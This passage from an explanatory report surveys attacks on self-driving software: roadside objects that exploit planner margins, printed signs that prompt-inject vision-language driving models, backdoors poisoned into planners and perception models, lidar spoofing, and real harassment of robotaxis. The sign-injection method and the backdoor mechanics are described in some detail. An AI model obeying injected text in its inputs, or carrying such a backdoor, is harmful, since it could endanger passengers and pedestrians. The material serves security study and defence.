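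Most of the other flaws also come from a reasonable rule with a badly chosen threshold. At an intersection with stop signs on every road, Apollo waits for the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it. It counts any within five metres of the centre of a lane, which can include bicycles parked off the road. In the simulator, the vehicle waited at an empty intersection for parked bicycles to go.

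Before changing lanes, Apollo checks whether any part of another vehicle is within 2.5 metres of the target lane's centre. If so, it counts that vehicle as being in the lane. Suppose the lanes are 3.55 metres wide and a car 2.11 metres wide is following in the middle of the ADS's own lane. The nearest side of that car is 3.55 − 1.055 = 2.495 metres from the centre of the target lane, so Apollo counts the car as an obstacle there even though it hasn't entered that lane. By following closely, the car's driver can keep the ADS from changing lanes until the ADS misses its turn.

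Apollo also has a rule against overtaking a queue. If a stationary vehicle ahead has another object in front of it, the planner treats them as waiting traffic and stays behind. This is sensible in a traffic jam, but if the vehicle is a lorry being unloaded and the object is a box, the ADS waits behind the lorry even though there is no queue.

Stopping for a pedestrian who is standing near a crosswalk is less clearly a flaw. Wan and colleagues count it as one because the person is off the road and not moving, though many careful drivers would stop too. A human driver would soon work out that the person doesn't want to cross, whereas Apollo's vehicle waits for as long as the person stands there.

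Only one of the nine flaws looks like a simple programming mistake. When Apollo checks whether an obstacle is blocking its sensors' view, it fails to reset some values between obstacles. It can then treat two small boxes on opposite sides of the road as one very wide obstruction.

### What the real-car test involved

Wan and colleagues marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, placed a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and drove a real car through it manually for safety. They ran the recorded sensor data through Autoware's software, which detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This is good evidence that real sensor data can trigger the flaw, but the permanent stops all happened in simulation. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2022), announced the study as a test of how driverless cars react to ordinary roadside objects, although a person drove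 the real car. The announcement includes no response from the developers of Apollo or Autoware.

The study also covers only open-source planners. Wan and colleagues suspect commercial ones have similar flaws, and they point to a video of a Waymo vehicle held up for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The vehicle's display showed the surroundings correctly, which suggests planning was at fault, but outsiders can't confirm this. The vehicle requested remote help twice, which made things worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come out.

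### Why the margins are hard to fix

A patch can correct the programming mistake. Reducing the margins could address the other eight flaws, but it would also leave less room for errors in measurement and steering beside every other obstacle. With a margin of 0.25 metres instead of 0.4, the usable width in the 2.7-metre lane would be 2.2 metres, enough for Apollo's vehicle.

Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that depends on speed, since a slow vehicle needs less room. The vehicle could then creep past the boxes, and the attack would delay it by a few seconds. They warn that such a margin would also have to account for the vehicle's size and the state of the road, and they didn't build or test one. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects. That seems less promising, because Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, told UC Irvine that a vehicle can't tell whether someone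 left an object there on purpose.

PlanFuzz looks only for cases where the planner is too cautious. A newer tool, *SafePlanner* (2026), searches Apollo's planner for hazardous behaviour. *SafePlanner* points out that a planning failure often develops over many frames, which makes it hard to work out which part of the code caused it. Neither kind of testing can prove that a planner has no flaws left. Making a planner less cautious to fix the failures PlanFuzz looks for can also introduce hazardous behaviour.

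### When a sign becomes a command

Traditional sign recognition chooses from a fixed list of sign types, such as stop signs and speed limits. A fake stop sign can mislead it, but a board with an unfamiliar sentence has no effect. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, can interpret any sentence. Developers want this ability for rare situations, such as a road worker holding up a handwritten sign.

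The model receives the developers' question and the camera images together, and nothing reliably separates the developers' instructions from words that happen to be in the picture. An attacker can exploit this by putting a command where the model will read it, which is called prompt injection. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, did this with signs. If f is the model, p the developers' question and Iᵢ one of several camera images, the attacker tries to

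choose the sign s that maximises the number of images for which f( p, Iᵢ with s ) = the attacker's chosen answer

The attacker uses several images because they don't know exactly what the camera will see. In the first stage of the search, another language model proposes short commands, and the attacker keeps a list of candidates and their results. In the second stage, a program tries combinations of wording and colour. This is a black-box attack, but the attacker must be able to query the model and know its task and the developers' prompt.

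Burbano and colleagues attacked DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera images, ending with a driving decision. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL 2.5, two general-purpose models they had not trained for driving. They also built a similar system for a small robot car. Another robot blocked the car's way, and they placed printed signs on or beside that robot. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, such as "proceed" when it should stop.

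| Test | Model | Attacker's answer without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, images not used in the search | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| DriveLM, images not used in the search | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | InternVL | 17% | 42% |

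Attacks succeeded less often against InternVL than against GPT-4o. But in the DriveLM test, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, so it would have been unfit to drive even without an attacker. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable to signs because it reads text better.

In one answer from the robot test, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision but concluded that the sign suggested it was safe. In a DriveLM scene, a sign changed its decision from braking to turning left, even though pedestrians were crossing. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand them.

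The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the DriveLM tests where the attacker wanted GPT-4o to proceed, a well-chosen phrase in plain colours succeeded 66% of the time, and a randomly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded 58% of the time. Optimising both the phrase and the colours raised the success rate to 84%. An attacker with no optimisation software could therefore still succeed fairly often by guessing a good phrase. But some plain signs failed completely, including one that worked after the researchers changed its colours.

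### How much control such models have

The percentages measure single decisions. In the DriveLM tests, Burbano and colleagues digitally added the signs to recorded images, and in the robot tests they evaluated photographs taken from the robot's position. They didn't test a road vehicle, and their driving tests had no separate software to check the model's decision for collisions.

A safety check like Waymo's should prevent a vehicle from following a sign into a pedestrian, but it could still let the vehicle stop needlessly for a false "road closed" sign. The most likely result of a text attack on a vehicle with a good safety check is therefore another semantic denial of service.

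Some vehicles on the road use vision-language models. Waymo's system, as the company described it in 2025, includes one developed from Google's Gemini to interpret rare and complicated scenes. The decoder that generates trajectories receives the model's output alongside information from the other sensors, and the separate onboard layer still checks the result. In 2025 Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, began shipping driver assistance with a vision-language-action model, which also produces the driving path itself. Burbano and colleagues tested neither system, and their success rates are weak evidence of how either would respond to an attack, because both companies trained their models for driving and put other software around them.

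Making the model ignore all text would be the simplest defence, but then it couldn't follow a road worker's sign, which is part of the reason for using the model. Requiring proof of who wrote a sign might work in a home, where the people giving commands are known, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. They propose training models to resist malicious signs and filtering suspicious text, but didn't test either defence.

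### Pushing a learned path aside

Inputs other than words can also mislead a trained planner. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three models that plan a vehicle's path from 97 numbers describing the vehicle's own motion, its lane and the ten nearest road users. The models ran on live data in a full-size Audi Q8, but their output never reached the steering or brakes.

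Without an attack, the average and final errors were both below 0.08 metres. The researchers then used the models' internal parameters to find the most damaging changes to the inputs, changing each number by at most 0.05. A one-step calculation increased the final error by 1.8 to 2.9 metres. Repeating the calculation ten times often increased the final error by more than five metres, and in the worst case by almost eight. An error of that size could take a vehicle well out of its lane.

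The same limit of 0.05 applies to quantities with very different units. It allows a five-centimetre change in another car's position, which hardly matters. But if the lane's curvature is in the usual unit, one divided by the radius in metres, the limit allows a straight road to become a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The attack also changed the numbers that indicate whether a road user exists, which should only be zero or one. Some of the eight-metre error may therefore come from inputs that no real scene could produce.

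Mohan and colleagues assume that the attacker has already bypassed or compromised perception. Their result is therefore more useful as a warning about testing, because all three models looked almost equally accurate before the attack but their errors differed considerably during it.

### Hiding a trigger in the training

With a backdoor, the attacker does most of the work before the vehicle reaches the road. Suppose a developer trains a planner on 100,000 recorded driving clips, and an attacker can alter 500 of them. The attacker adds the same unusual pattern to each one, such as a particular symbol on the car ahead, and changes the correct answer to "brake". Training adjusts the model to reduce

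total error = error on the 99,500 normal clips + error on the 500 altered clips

Because the pattern appears nowhere else, the model can learn to brake for it without otherwise driving differently, including in the developer's tests on new clips.

More testing of the same kind is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If the trigger pattern appears by chance in one clip out of ten million, a test on 100,000 clips has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the developer would see only one unexplained stop among 100,000 results and might well treat it as an ordinary error. To find the backdoor on purpose, the developer would have to guess the pattern, inspect the training data or look for unusual structure inside the model.

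Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), trained a trajectory predictor to forecast a false path whenever another vehicle made a chosen manoeuvre, such as braking. The trigger worked even when that vehicle was behind the car whose path the model was predicting, where its braking should have made no difference. Checking whether the forecast left the road missed some triggers. Grouping similar training examples so that a person could inspect the odd ones was more promising.

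VillainNet, an attack that researchers at Georgia Tech presented in October 2025, hides a backdoor in part of a "supernet", where it is harder to find. A supernet is a large neural network that contains many smaller ones, and a vehicle can switch between them as conditions change, for example to get a faster answer at high speed. The backdoor works only in the smaller networks that the attacker has chosen, so a developer who tests the others finds nothing, even with the right trigger. The researchers estimated that finding the backdoor takes, on average, about 66 times as much computation as finding an ordinary one.

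VillainNet succeeded about 99% of the time when triggered. The researchers altered image classifiers, including one that recognises traffic signs, so the attack affected perception rather than prediction or planning. That rate applies only if the attacker has already tampered with the training, the developer has deployed the result, the vehicle is using one of the smaller networks the attacker targeted, and the trigger is in view. If there were a 10% chance of all those conditions being met, the overall chance of success would be about 9.9%. Even then, the misread sign might not change what the vehicle does.

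### What each attacker needs

The three kinds of attack differ most in the access they require and in how many vehicles they can affect.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker must know | Which vehicles it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside objects | Ordinary objects and a suitable stretch of road | A flaw in the planner's margins, from its code or from watching vehicles | Any vehicle with that flaw that passes the spot |
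| Printed sign | A sign in view of the cameras | Roughly how the model responds to text, and ideally its prompt | Vehicles in which a language model influences driving |
| Backdoor | Access to training data, training or software updates, and later a trigger on the road | How the developer trains and tests the model | Potentially every vehicle that receives the altered model |

Attacks with roadside objects require the least skill, and people have already stopped robotaxis even more simply, with traffic cones. The damage is also easy to undo, since someone can pick up the boxes. An attacker with a sign needs a more specific target, because the sign works only if the vehicle's software takes into account what it reads.

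A backdoor takes far more preparation. Employees of the developer or its suppliers are best placed to install one, although a state could also coerce a supplier. The attacker still has to present the trigger to each vehicle, but a common object or an image on many billboards could reach many vehicles and cause a correlated failure. The developer would then have to identify the altered model, replace it in every vehicle and make sure the replacement wasn't trained on the same poisoned data, because moving an object wouldn't solve the problem.

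## Do attacks shown in the laboratory work on whole vehicles?

A few attacks on driving software have worked on complete cars, including commercial ones, but others that looked strong against a single component did not change how the vehicle drove. Most published success rates count wrong outputs from one component, such as a false forecast or a missed stop sign, and a vehicle can make many such errors without driving differently.

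### Why a component error often fades

An ADS usually has several kinds of sensor, and they may disagree. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, using a laser to hide an obstacle from the lidar leads to a collision only if the software gives the lidar more weight than the other sensors, and if the obstacle stays hidden almost continuously while the vehicle is close to it.

Tracking reduces the effect of brief detection errors. A hypothetical tracker might drop an object only after the detector has missed it in 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds of video at 30 frames per second. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding the object in each frame, the chance of hiding it for a given two seconds is 0.9⁶⁰, or less than 0.2%. With a 98% chance per frame, this rises to only about 30%. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on camera detection can succeed up to 98% of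 the time and still not affect tracking.

The planner also replans repeatedly, so it can correct earlier errors, and this reduced collisions in simulations by Cao and colleagues. Many cars also have automatic emergency braking that works separately from the planner. It can stop the car for an obstacle that the planner didn't respond to, unless it relies on the same spoofed sensor. It can't correct a needless stop.

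These safeguards work less well against an adversarial trajectory, because the sensors and the tracker measure the drifting car correctly. Replanning helps only if the next forecast is better. Results for fake signs and false lidar points therefore don't show how well a vehicle would cope with a driver who tries to mislead it.

### How an error can grow

Small errors can also grow between sensing and steering. Zhang, Luo and colleagues trace one attack in which false lidar points corrupt the vehicle's estimate of its own motion. The planner then works from the wrong position or heading, and the vehicle can leave the road even though it has recognised every object correctly. An uncorrected heading error of two degrees puts the vehicle about 1.7 metres off course after 50 metres.

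A learned planner can compound its own mistakes. Mohan and colleagues point out that models trained to copy recorded driving are prone to this, because a small mistake takes the vehicle into a situation the recordings don't cover, where the next mistake is likely to be larger.

Only a closed-loop test can capture this growth, or a recovery, because in such a test the model's output controls the vehicle and so changes what the sensors record next. In an open-loop test, such as the one Mohan and colleagues ran in their Audi, the model's output does not affect how the vehicle drives. The error of almost eight metres in that test might have shrunk or grown if the model had been steering.

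### Few studies test the whole vehicle

In 2022, Shen and colleagues found that only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences they surveyed (25.4%) had been tested for their effect on the vehicle's driving behaviour. The share was 7.4% for camera-based object detection, the most studied component. In research on attacks against drones, it was 100%.

Cost is one obstacle to testing attacks on real vehicles. Shen and colleagues put the price of a test vehicle at about $250,000, before the cost of a test track and the risk of wrecking the vehicle. They therefore favour simulation and built a shared platform for it called PASS. When they used PASS to test attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole vehicle.

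Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose a scale for how close an attack has come to real traffic:

| Level | What researchers or attackers have shown |
|---|---|
| I | The attack works on a type of AI used in vehicles, but on an unrelated task such as face detection |
| II | It works on a driving task, such as classifying traffic signs |
| III | It works in a vehicle or a similar testbed under safe conditions |
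| IV | It affects a vehicle on the road |

Most of the attacks they list are at level II, including both attacks on planners. Of the attacks that change what a deployed model receives, only one, an attack on traffic signs, reached level III. A backdoor in a lane detector also reached level III, on a small testbed vehicle. The only entries that involve level IV are incidents that they believe nobody caused on purpose.

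The scale leaves out a lot that matters for risk. Level III covers both small testbeds and full-size cars, regardless of the vehicle's speed or whether the software was in control. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that an attack can also appear at level IV without earlier research at the lower levels.

Grosse and Alahi (2024) reached a similar conclusion about testing in a larger review, *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, which covers more than 170 papers and assesses attacks by their exposure and severity. They call for more realistic evaluations, more studies of complete systems, and more work on whether an attack built for one model transfers to another. Their measures are qualitative, so they don't give the probability that someone will try an attack. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network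 Limitations*, add that the assessment is not a complete threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the procedure in the vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434.

### Hidden stop signs that the vehicle still obeyed

Stop signs are the best-studied example of the difference between an attack's effect on one component and its effect on the whole vehicle. Several research groups have designed patterns that keep a detector from recognising a stop sign when stuck on it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a vehicle would then drive past the sign without stopping.

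The researchers printed full-size signs with three published attacks and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They ran the videos through four object detectors and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then used these rates in a simulator, where a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard controllers drove the vehicle at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

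The attacks had average success rates of up to 71.2% against the detectors, but in the simulator the vehicle never passed the stop line in ten runs of each attack at each speed. It always started tracking the sign before it had to brake. At 30 mph, it had to brake at about 15 metres, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

The highest success rate also owes little to the attack. It belongs to an attack on an older detector, YOLO v2, which found the signs at these rates:

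| Distance from the sign | Ordinary sign | Sign with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 metres | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 metres | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 metres | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 metres | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 metres | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 metres | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is the average share of missed detections over nine distance ranges (the last row combines four of them). The same average for an ordinary sign is 66.4%, because this detector couldn't recognise any sign from far away. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack had a clear effect only in the last ten metres, which was too late to matter.

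Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed an attack for the whole vehicle. Earlier attackers had trained their patterns on images in which the signs weren't the sizes a camera records as a vehicle approaches, and they hadn't considered where the vehicle must start braking. Correcting both problems raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points in simulation. The earlier attacks failed because they weren't designed for the whole vehicle, so their failure is weak evidence of how well the vehicle would resist a better attack.

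### Sign attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition on the road, and claimed to be the first such demonstration. The result comes from one car, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs with patterns from the three attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests. They didn't have access to the cars' software, so they designed each pattern against two public detectors and then tried it on the cars. They tested 30 combinations of sign, pattern and car three times each.

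The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 and never in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

Those earlier numbers were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two that worked had a rate of 18.9%. Both of the successful attacks fooled the same car's stop-sign recognition, but no attack fooled that car's speed-limit recognition.

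Wang, Xie and colleagues found that the failures may occur because some cars remember signs. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that fakes a sign has to work only once. An attack that works in every other frame could therefore always fail to hide a sign but always succeed in faking one. When the researchers accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

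Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that failed had it. The commercial detectors may differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to work.

The tests were also narrow. The researchers drove at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park and judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display. They didn't measure whether the car would have slowed down or stopped, and they didn't test robotaxis. They estimate their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this assumes one model represents everything its brand sells.

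### Phantoms on the road and on billboards

Some simpler attacks have changed how a commercial car drives. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) tested a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630 PRO driver-assistance system with "phantoms", which are images of objects or signs with no physical depth. An attacker could project a phantom from a drone or show it on a hacked digital billboard. In the experiments, phantoms triggered braking, steering into the lane of oncoming traffic and notices about false road signs.

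Later that year, a second paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), showed that the image could be very brief. In one test, the researchers added a stop sign to a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. A camera that records 30 frames a second would capture the sign in about four frames. Brief errors evidently don't always fade, and the result fits the finding that faking a sign is easier than hiding one.

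These are among the strongest results on whole vehicles, because an image triggered the brakes of a car that people could buy. But they concern driver assistance from 2020, with a human responsible for the car. A robotaxi with lidar can directly detect that a projected pedestrian is flat, though it may still have to rely on its cameras to read a sign.

### Lasers against lidar

Attacks on lidar have become much more practical since 2019. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) described attempts to create a false obstacle in Apollo by replaying laser pulses from an earlier attack. The pulses added points to the scan, but none of the attempts produced an obstacle. A real car seven metres away covers a much wider angle and returns many more points than the researchers could fake, so Apollo's detector didn't recognise the false points as an object.

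Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reported in 2024 that researchers had tested nine commercial lidars and found weaknesses in both first-generation and later models. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) demonstrated attacks from 110 metres away on a vehicle driving at 60 km/h. Their equipment finds and follows the vehicle's lidar and aims the laser automatically. At that speed, the vehicle takes 6.6 seconds to cover 110 metres, long enough for an attacker to keep an obstacle hidden during the whole approach.

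Some newer lidars mark their own pulses so they can reject any other pulses, a method called pulse fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues designed an attack that can hide objects even from these lidars, if the attacker knows something about the lidar's scan timing.

They also tried to hide an obstacle from a vehicle equipped with Autoware, at night on a closed private road and at only 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. The 60 km/h result therefore shows that an attacker can reach the sensor of a fast-moving vehicle, but they tested the complete driving software only at walking pace. The vehicle was a research platform, so neither result shows what a commercial robotaxi with several lidars, cameras and radar would do.

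### No adversarial trajectory against a commercial driverless vehicle

No one drove an adversarial trajectory near a commercial driverless vehicle in any of the published studies of these attacks discussed here, from Zhang, Hu and colleagues in 2022 to Li and colleagues in 2026. Companies may have run such tests privately.

None of the closest experiments used a real attacking car against a real automated vehicle. Bai and colleagues simulated the attacking cars, Mohan and colleagues changed numbers inside the software instead of changing how another car drove, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues worked in a simulator.

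In a real test, someone would have to drive the path accurately without knowing the company's predictor, and the vehicle's tracker might smooth out the movement. Any of these difficulties could defeat an attack that uses one of the more elaborate paths. A simple drift toward the lane line is much easier to drive and so more likely to work on a real vehicle, though the vehicle may only slow down briefly.

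### Two ways to read the gap

One explanation for the difference between laboratory and vehicle results is that the attacks are weaker than their success rates suggest. The stop-sign results support this explanation. An attack with a 71% success rate against a detector led to no violations, and attacks failed in 28 of 30 tests on commercial cars. An attack copied from a paper will probably fail on an unfamiliar car.

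The other explanation, which also has good support, is that researchers have hardly tested closed commercial systems, and nobody outside the companies knows how those systems would respond to an attack designed for them. Redesigning the stop-sign attack for the whole vehicle made it effective, and one commercial car was more vulnerable to two attacks than the research models had been. Reassurance has also proved premature before. Shen and colleagues describe a 2017 paper that concluded adversarial examples were no cause for worry in vehicles' object detection. Within a year, two other groups had demonstrated physical attacks on object detection.

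Which explanation matters more depends on the attacker. For someone with one try at an unknown vehicle, 6.67% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of hiding a sign. But someone who can buy or rent the same model can test all the published patterns in private and keep one that works. An owner of the vulnerable car in the study by Wang, Xie and colleagues would have found that two of the six stop-sign patterns worked every time. Private testing is much harder against a robotaxi whose software is not for sale, although a passenger or another driver can still watch how it reacts.

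Nobody has published a comparable test of attacks on prediction, so there is no figure like 6.67% for them. A robotaxi company could run such a test fairly easily, because it already owns the vehicles. A professional driver on a closed track could repeat a half-metre drift at different distances and speeds while engineers record how hard the robotaxi brakes.

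## What attacks on automated vehicles have happened on public roads?

No one has publicly documented a malicious attack on the prediction or planning software of a vehicle in ordinary traffic. The broadest official review is the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment that EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency completed on 30 January. It found no recorded attack directly on a vehicle's onboard AI, but warned that such an attack would be hard to prove or attribute because the systems are so complex.

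The group evidently wasn't counting demonstrations, since it also describes the phantom stop sign that halted a Tesla. However, people have blocked, trapped and burned driverless vehicles, mostly by methods that need no technical skill. Nearly all the vehicles attacked were Waymos in American cities, partly because Waymo had little competition. In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), it was the only company with commercial robotaxis in several US markets.

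### A stop sign on a T-shirt

The clearest case of someone deceiving a driverless vehicle in traffic is a video stunt from spring 2024. Jason Carr, an online video maker in Arizona, wore a T-shirt with a stop sign on it as Waymos approached, and they stopped. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), a machine-written entry in an incident database, attributes the stops to the software mistaking the shirt for a real sign.

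Some viewers thought the vehicle had stopped because Carr seemed about to step into the road. According to the car news site Carscoops, he tried again from the pavement and the vehicle still stopped, but at night it stopped only some of the time. The pavement test doesn't rule out the viewers' explanation, because a planner may also yield to a person waiting at the kerb. The night test is better evidence that the shirt mattered. Lidar detects a person equally well in the dark, so a vehicle that was only yielding to a pedestrian should have kept stopping. The shirt probably did fool the sign recognition, though Carr would have needed to stand in the same place in a plain shirt to be sure.

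This was an attack, even though Carr only wanted a video and nobody was hurt. It made the perception system detect a sign that wasn't there, and the planner responded correctly to that detection.

Other people test the vehicles by getting in their way. *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* (Herger, 2026) describes a person who did this to a Tesla robotaxi in September 2026. Herger recalled that Kyle Vogt, the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, had a series of videos of people jumping in front of automated cars. Carscoops' *PSA* (2026) warned readers not to play chicken with a Cybercab. These stunts involve no deception, because the person really is in the way.

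Drivers have also tried to run Waymos off the road, according to New York Times reporting cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. This report is the closest to the adversarial trajectories researchers have studied, but it gives no dates or details. A car that swerves at a robotaxi is also a real danger, so forecasting a collision is not a prediction error.

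### Cones, a toy sign and eggs

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel published a video showing how to disable a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group timed its "Week of Cone" to precede a state vote on letting Waymo and Cruise operate around the clock in San Francisco. The activists complained that the vehicles blocked buses and emergency services, and they told people to choose empty cars. The city's fire chief had similar complaints and had logged 66 incidents with robotaxis since May 2022. Cruise said the cones had little effect on its fleet but risked causing congestion.

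Placing a cone on the bonnet is a simple form of semantic denial of service, because the vehicle won't drive with an unexplained object against it and there is no driver to remove the cone. SFist (2023) suggested that the pranksters might be usefully testing the vehicles, since more serious attackers could follow if robotaxis became common.

Residents near two Waymo charging sites in Santa Monica also blocked arriving cars with cones and other obstructions, because the sites' noise and lights kept them awake at night. They called this "stacking the Waymos". The Independent reported that police made no arrests and that Waymo failed to get a restraining order against one resident.

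Up to 50 empty Waymos entered one dead-end street in Atlanta in a single hour, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back*. Residents put a child's plastic road sign at the entrance to keep them out, but eight cars came in anyway and got stuck trying to turn round. This is the nearest real counterpart to the roadside boxes that Wan and colleagues tested in simulation, because a small, harmless object apparently left cars stuck where a human could have driven out easily. It isn't clear whether the software treated the toy as a sign or as an obstacle.

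The longest campaign by one person was in Denver, where Waymo began service in September 2026. Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police linked one man to about 30 attacks. He blocked the vehicles with his Toyota and traffic cones, then threw eggs at them. Waymo took the cars out of service for cleaning, at a cost of about $2,000. The police had photographs and video of the man and had identified his car, but the district attorney's office saw no crime because there was no damage. The office later began collecting evidence of possible damage.

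### People who trap passengers

The same caution lets people hold a robotaxi in place while they threaten its passengers. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (Griffith, New York Times, March 2026) describes several cases. KQED reported one of them in more detail when it happened, and *Incident 1599* (AI Incident Database, 2026) covers a later one.

| Date and place | What people did | What happened | Source |
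|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, San Francisco | A man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped robotaxi with passengers inside | The vehicle was effectively disabled | Griffith |
| 2024, San Francisco | Two men stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the passenger's phone number | The car waited for them to move | KQED |
| May 2025, Los Angeles | Five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo, banged on its windows and told the passenger to open up | They gave up after about five minutes | Griffith |
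| January 2026, San Francisco | A man punched the windows and threatened to kill the three passengers | The car drove off after about six minutes, when he moved away | Griffith |
| 9 May 2026, San Francisco | One man held the bumper while the attackers smashed the windows | The passenger reported a possible cut from the glass and sought therapy | AI Incident Database |

None of these people misled the vehicle either. In January, Waymo told the passengers that it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. In May, its remote support staff also declined a passenger's request to move the car.

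The motives ranged from harassment to anger at robots. The evidence for robbery as a motive is weaker. In June, the Chinese motoring blog 智行汽车 relayed an unverified account in *拦车抢劫还能这么干* (2026) from a passenger who said robbers stopped his Waymo in San Francisco, smashed both front windows and punched him three times. This may be a retelling of the 9 May case.

Waymo told 404 Media in 2024 that such events were "exceedingly rare" among its 100,000 trips a week. That is probably true, because these cases span a period in which Waymo provided many millions of trips, but the company published no count of the events. The passenger in Los Angeles felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, but the passenger in the January case stopped using Waymo at night.

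This problem would be difficult to fix. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should try to escape even if it might hit someone. If Waymo allowed that, the software would have to distinguish an attacker from a drunk person, a confused pedestrian or someone asking for help, and a mistake could kill someone who meant no harm.

### Vandalism and arson

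The most destructive attacks have little to do with prediction or planning. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside it. The car burned, but it had no passengers and no injuries were reported. Mollman (2024), in *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*, wrote that it was unclear whether the crowd was hostile to robotaxis or had just got carried away.

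People also spray-painted Waymos and set them on fire in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. In July 2026, someone filmed a man dismantling a Waymo while standing on it in East Hollywood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had ‘ghost gun’* (2026). The same article reports that police detained a man in 2025 after he allegedly tried to get behind the wheel of a Waymo and drive off.

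Vandals have more time to damage a vehicle if its planner does not let it drive through a crowd. But a firework can also burn an ordinary parked car, so these cases are poor evidence of any weakness in the driving software.

### False orders to one street

People can also misdirect robotaxis without tampering with their driving software. In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people at what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street, where they all ordered a Waymo at the same time and nobody got in. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) quotes Walz as saying that the cars left after about ten minutes and that Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee. The fees would total $250 if all 50 people paid.

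Waymo eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the morning. Walz called the stunt a "Waymo DDoS", after the distributed denial-of-service attacks that overload a website with traffic from many computers. The comparison is fair because the prank exploited the dispatch system, which treated 50 orders to one street as genuine. Each car then drove correctly to the address it received. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) presents the prank as an example of attacks on the systems around a vehicle, though its main expert works for QNX, which sells software to carmakers.

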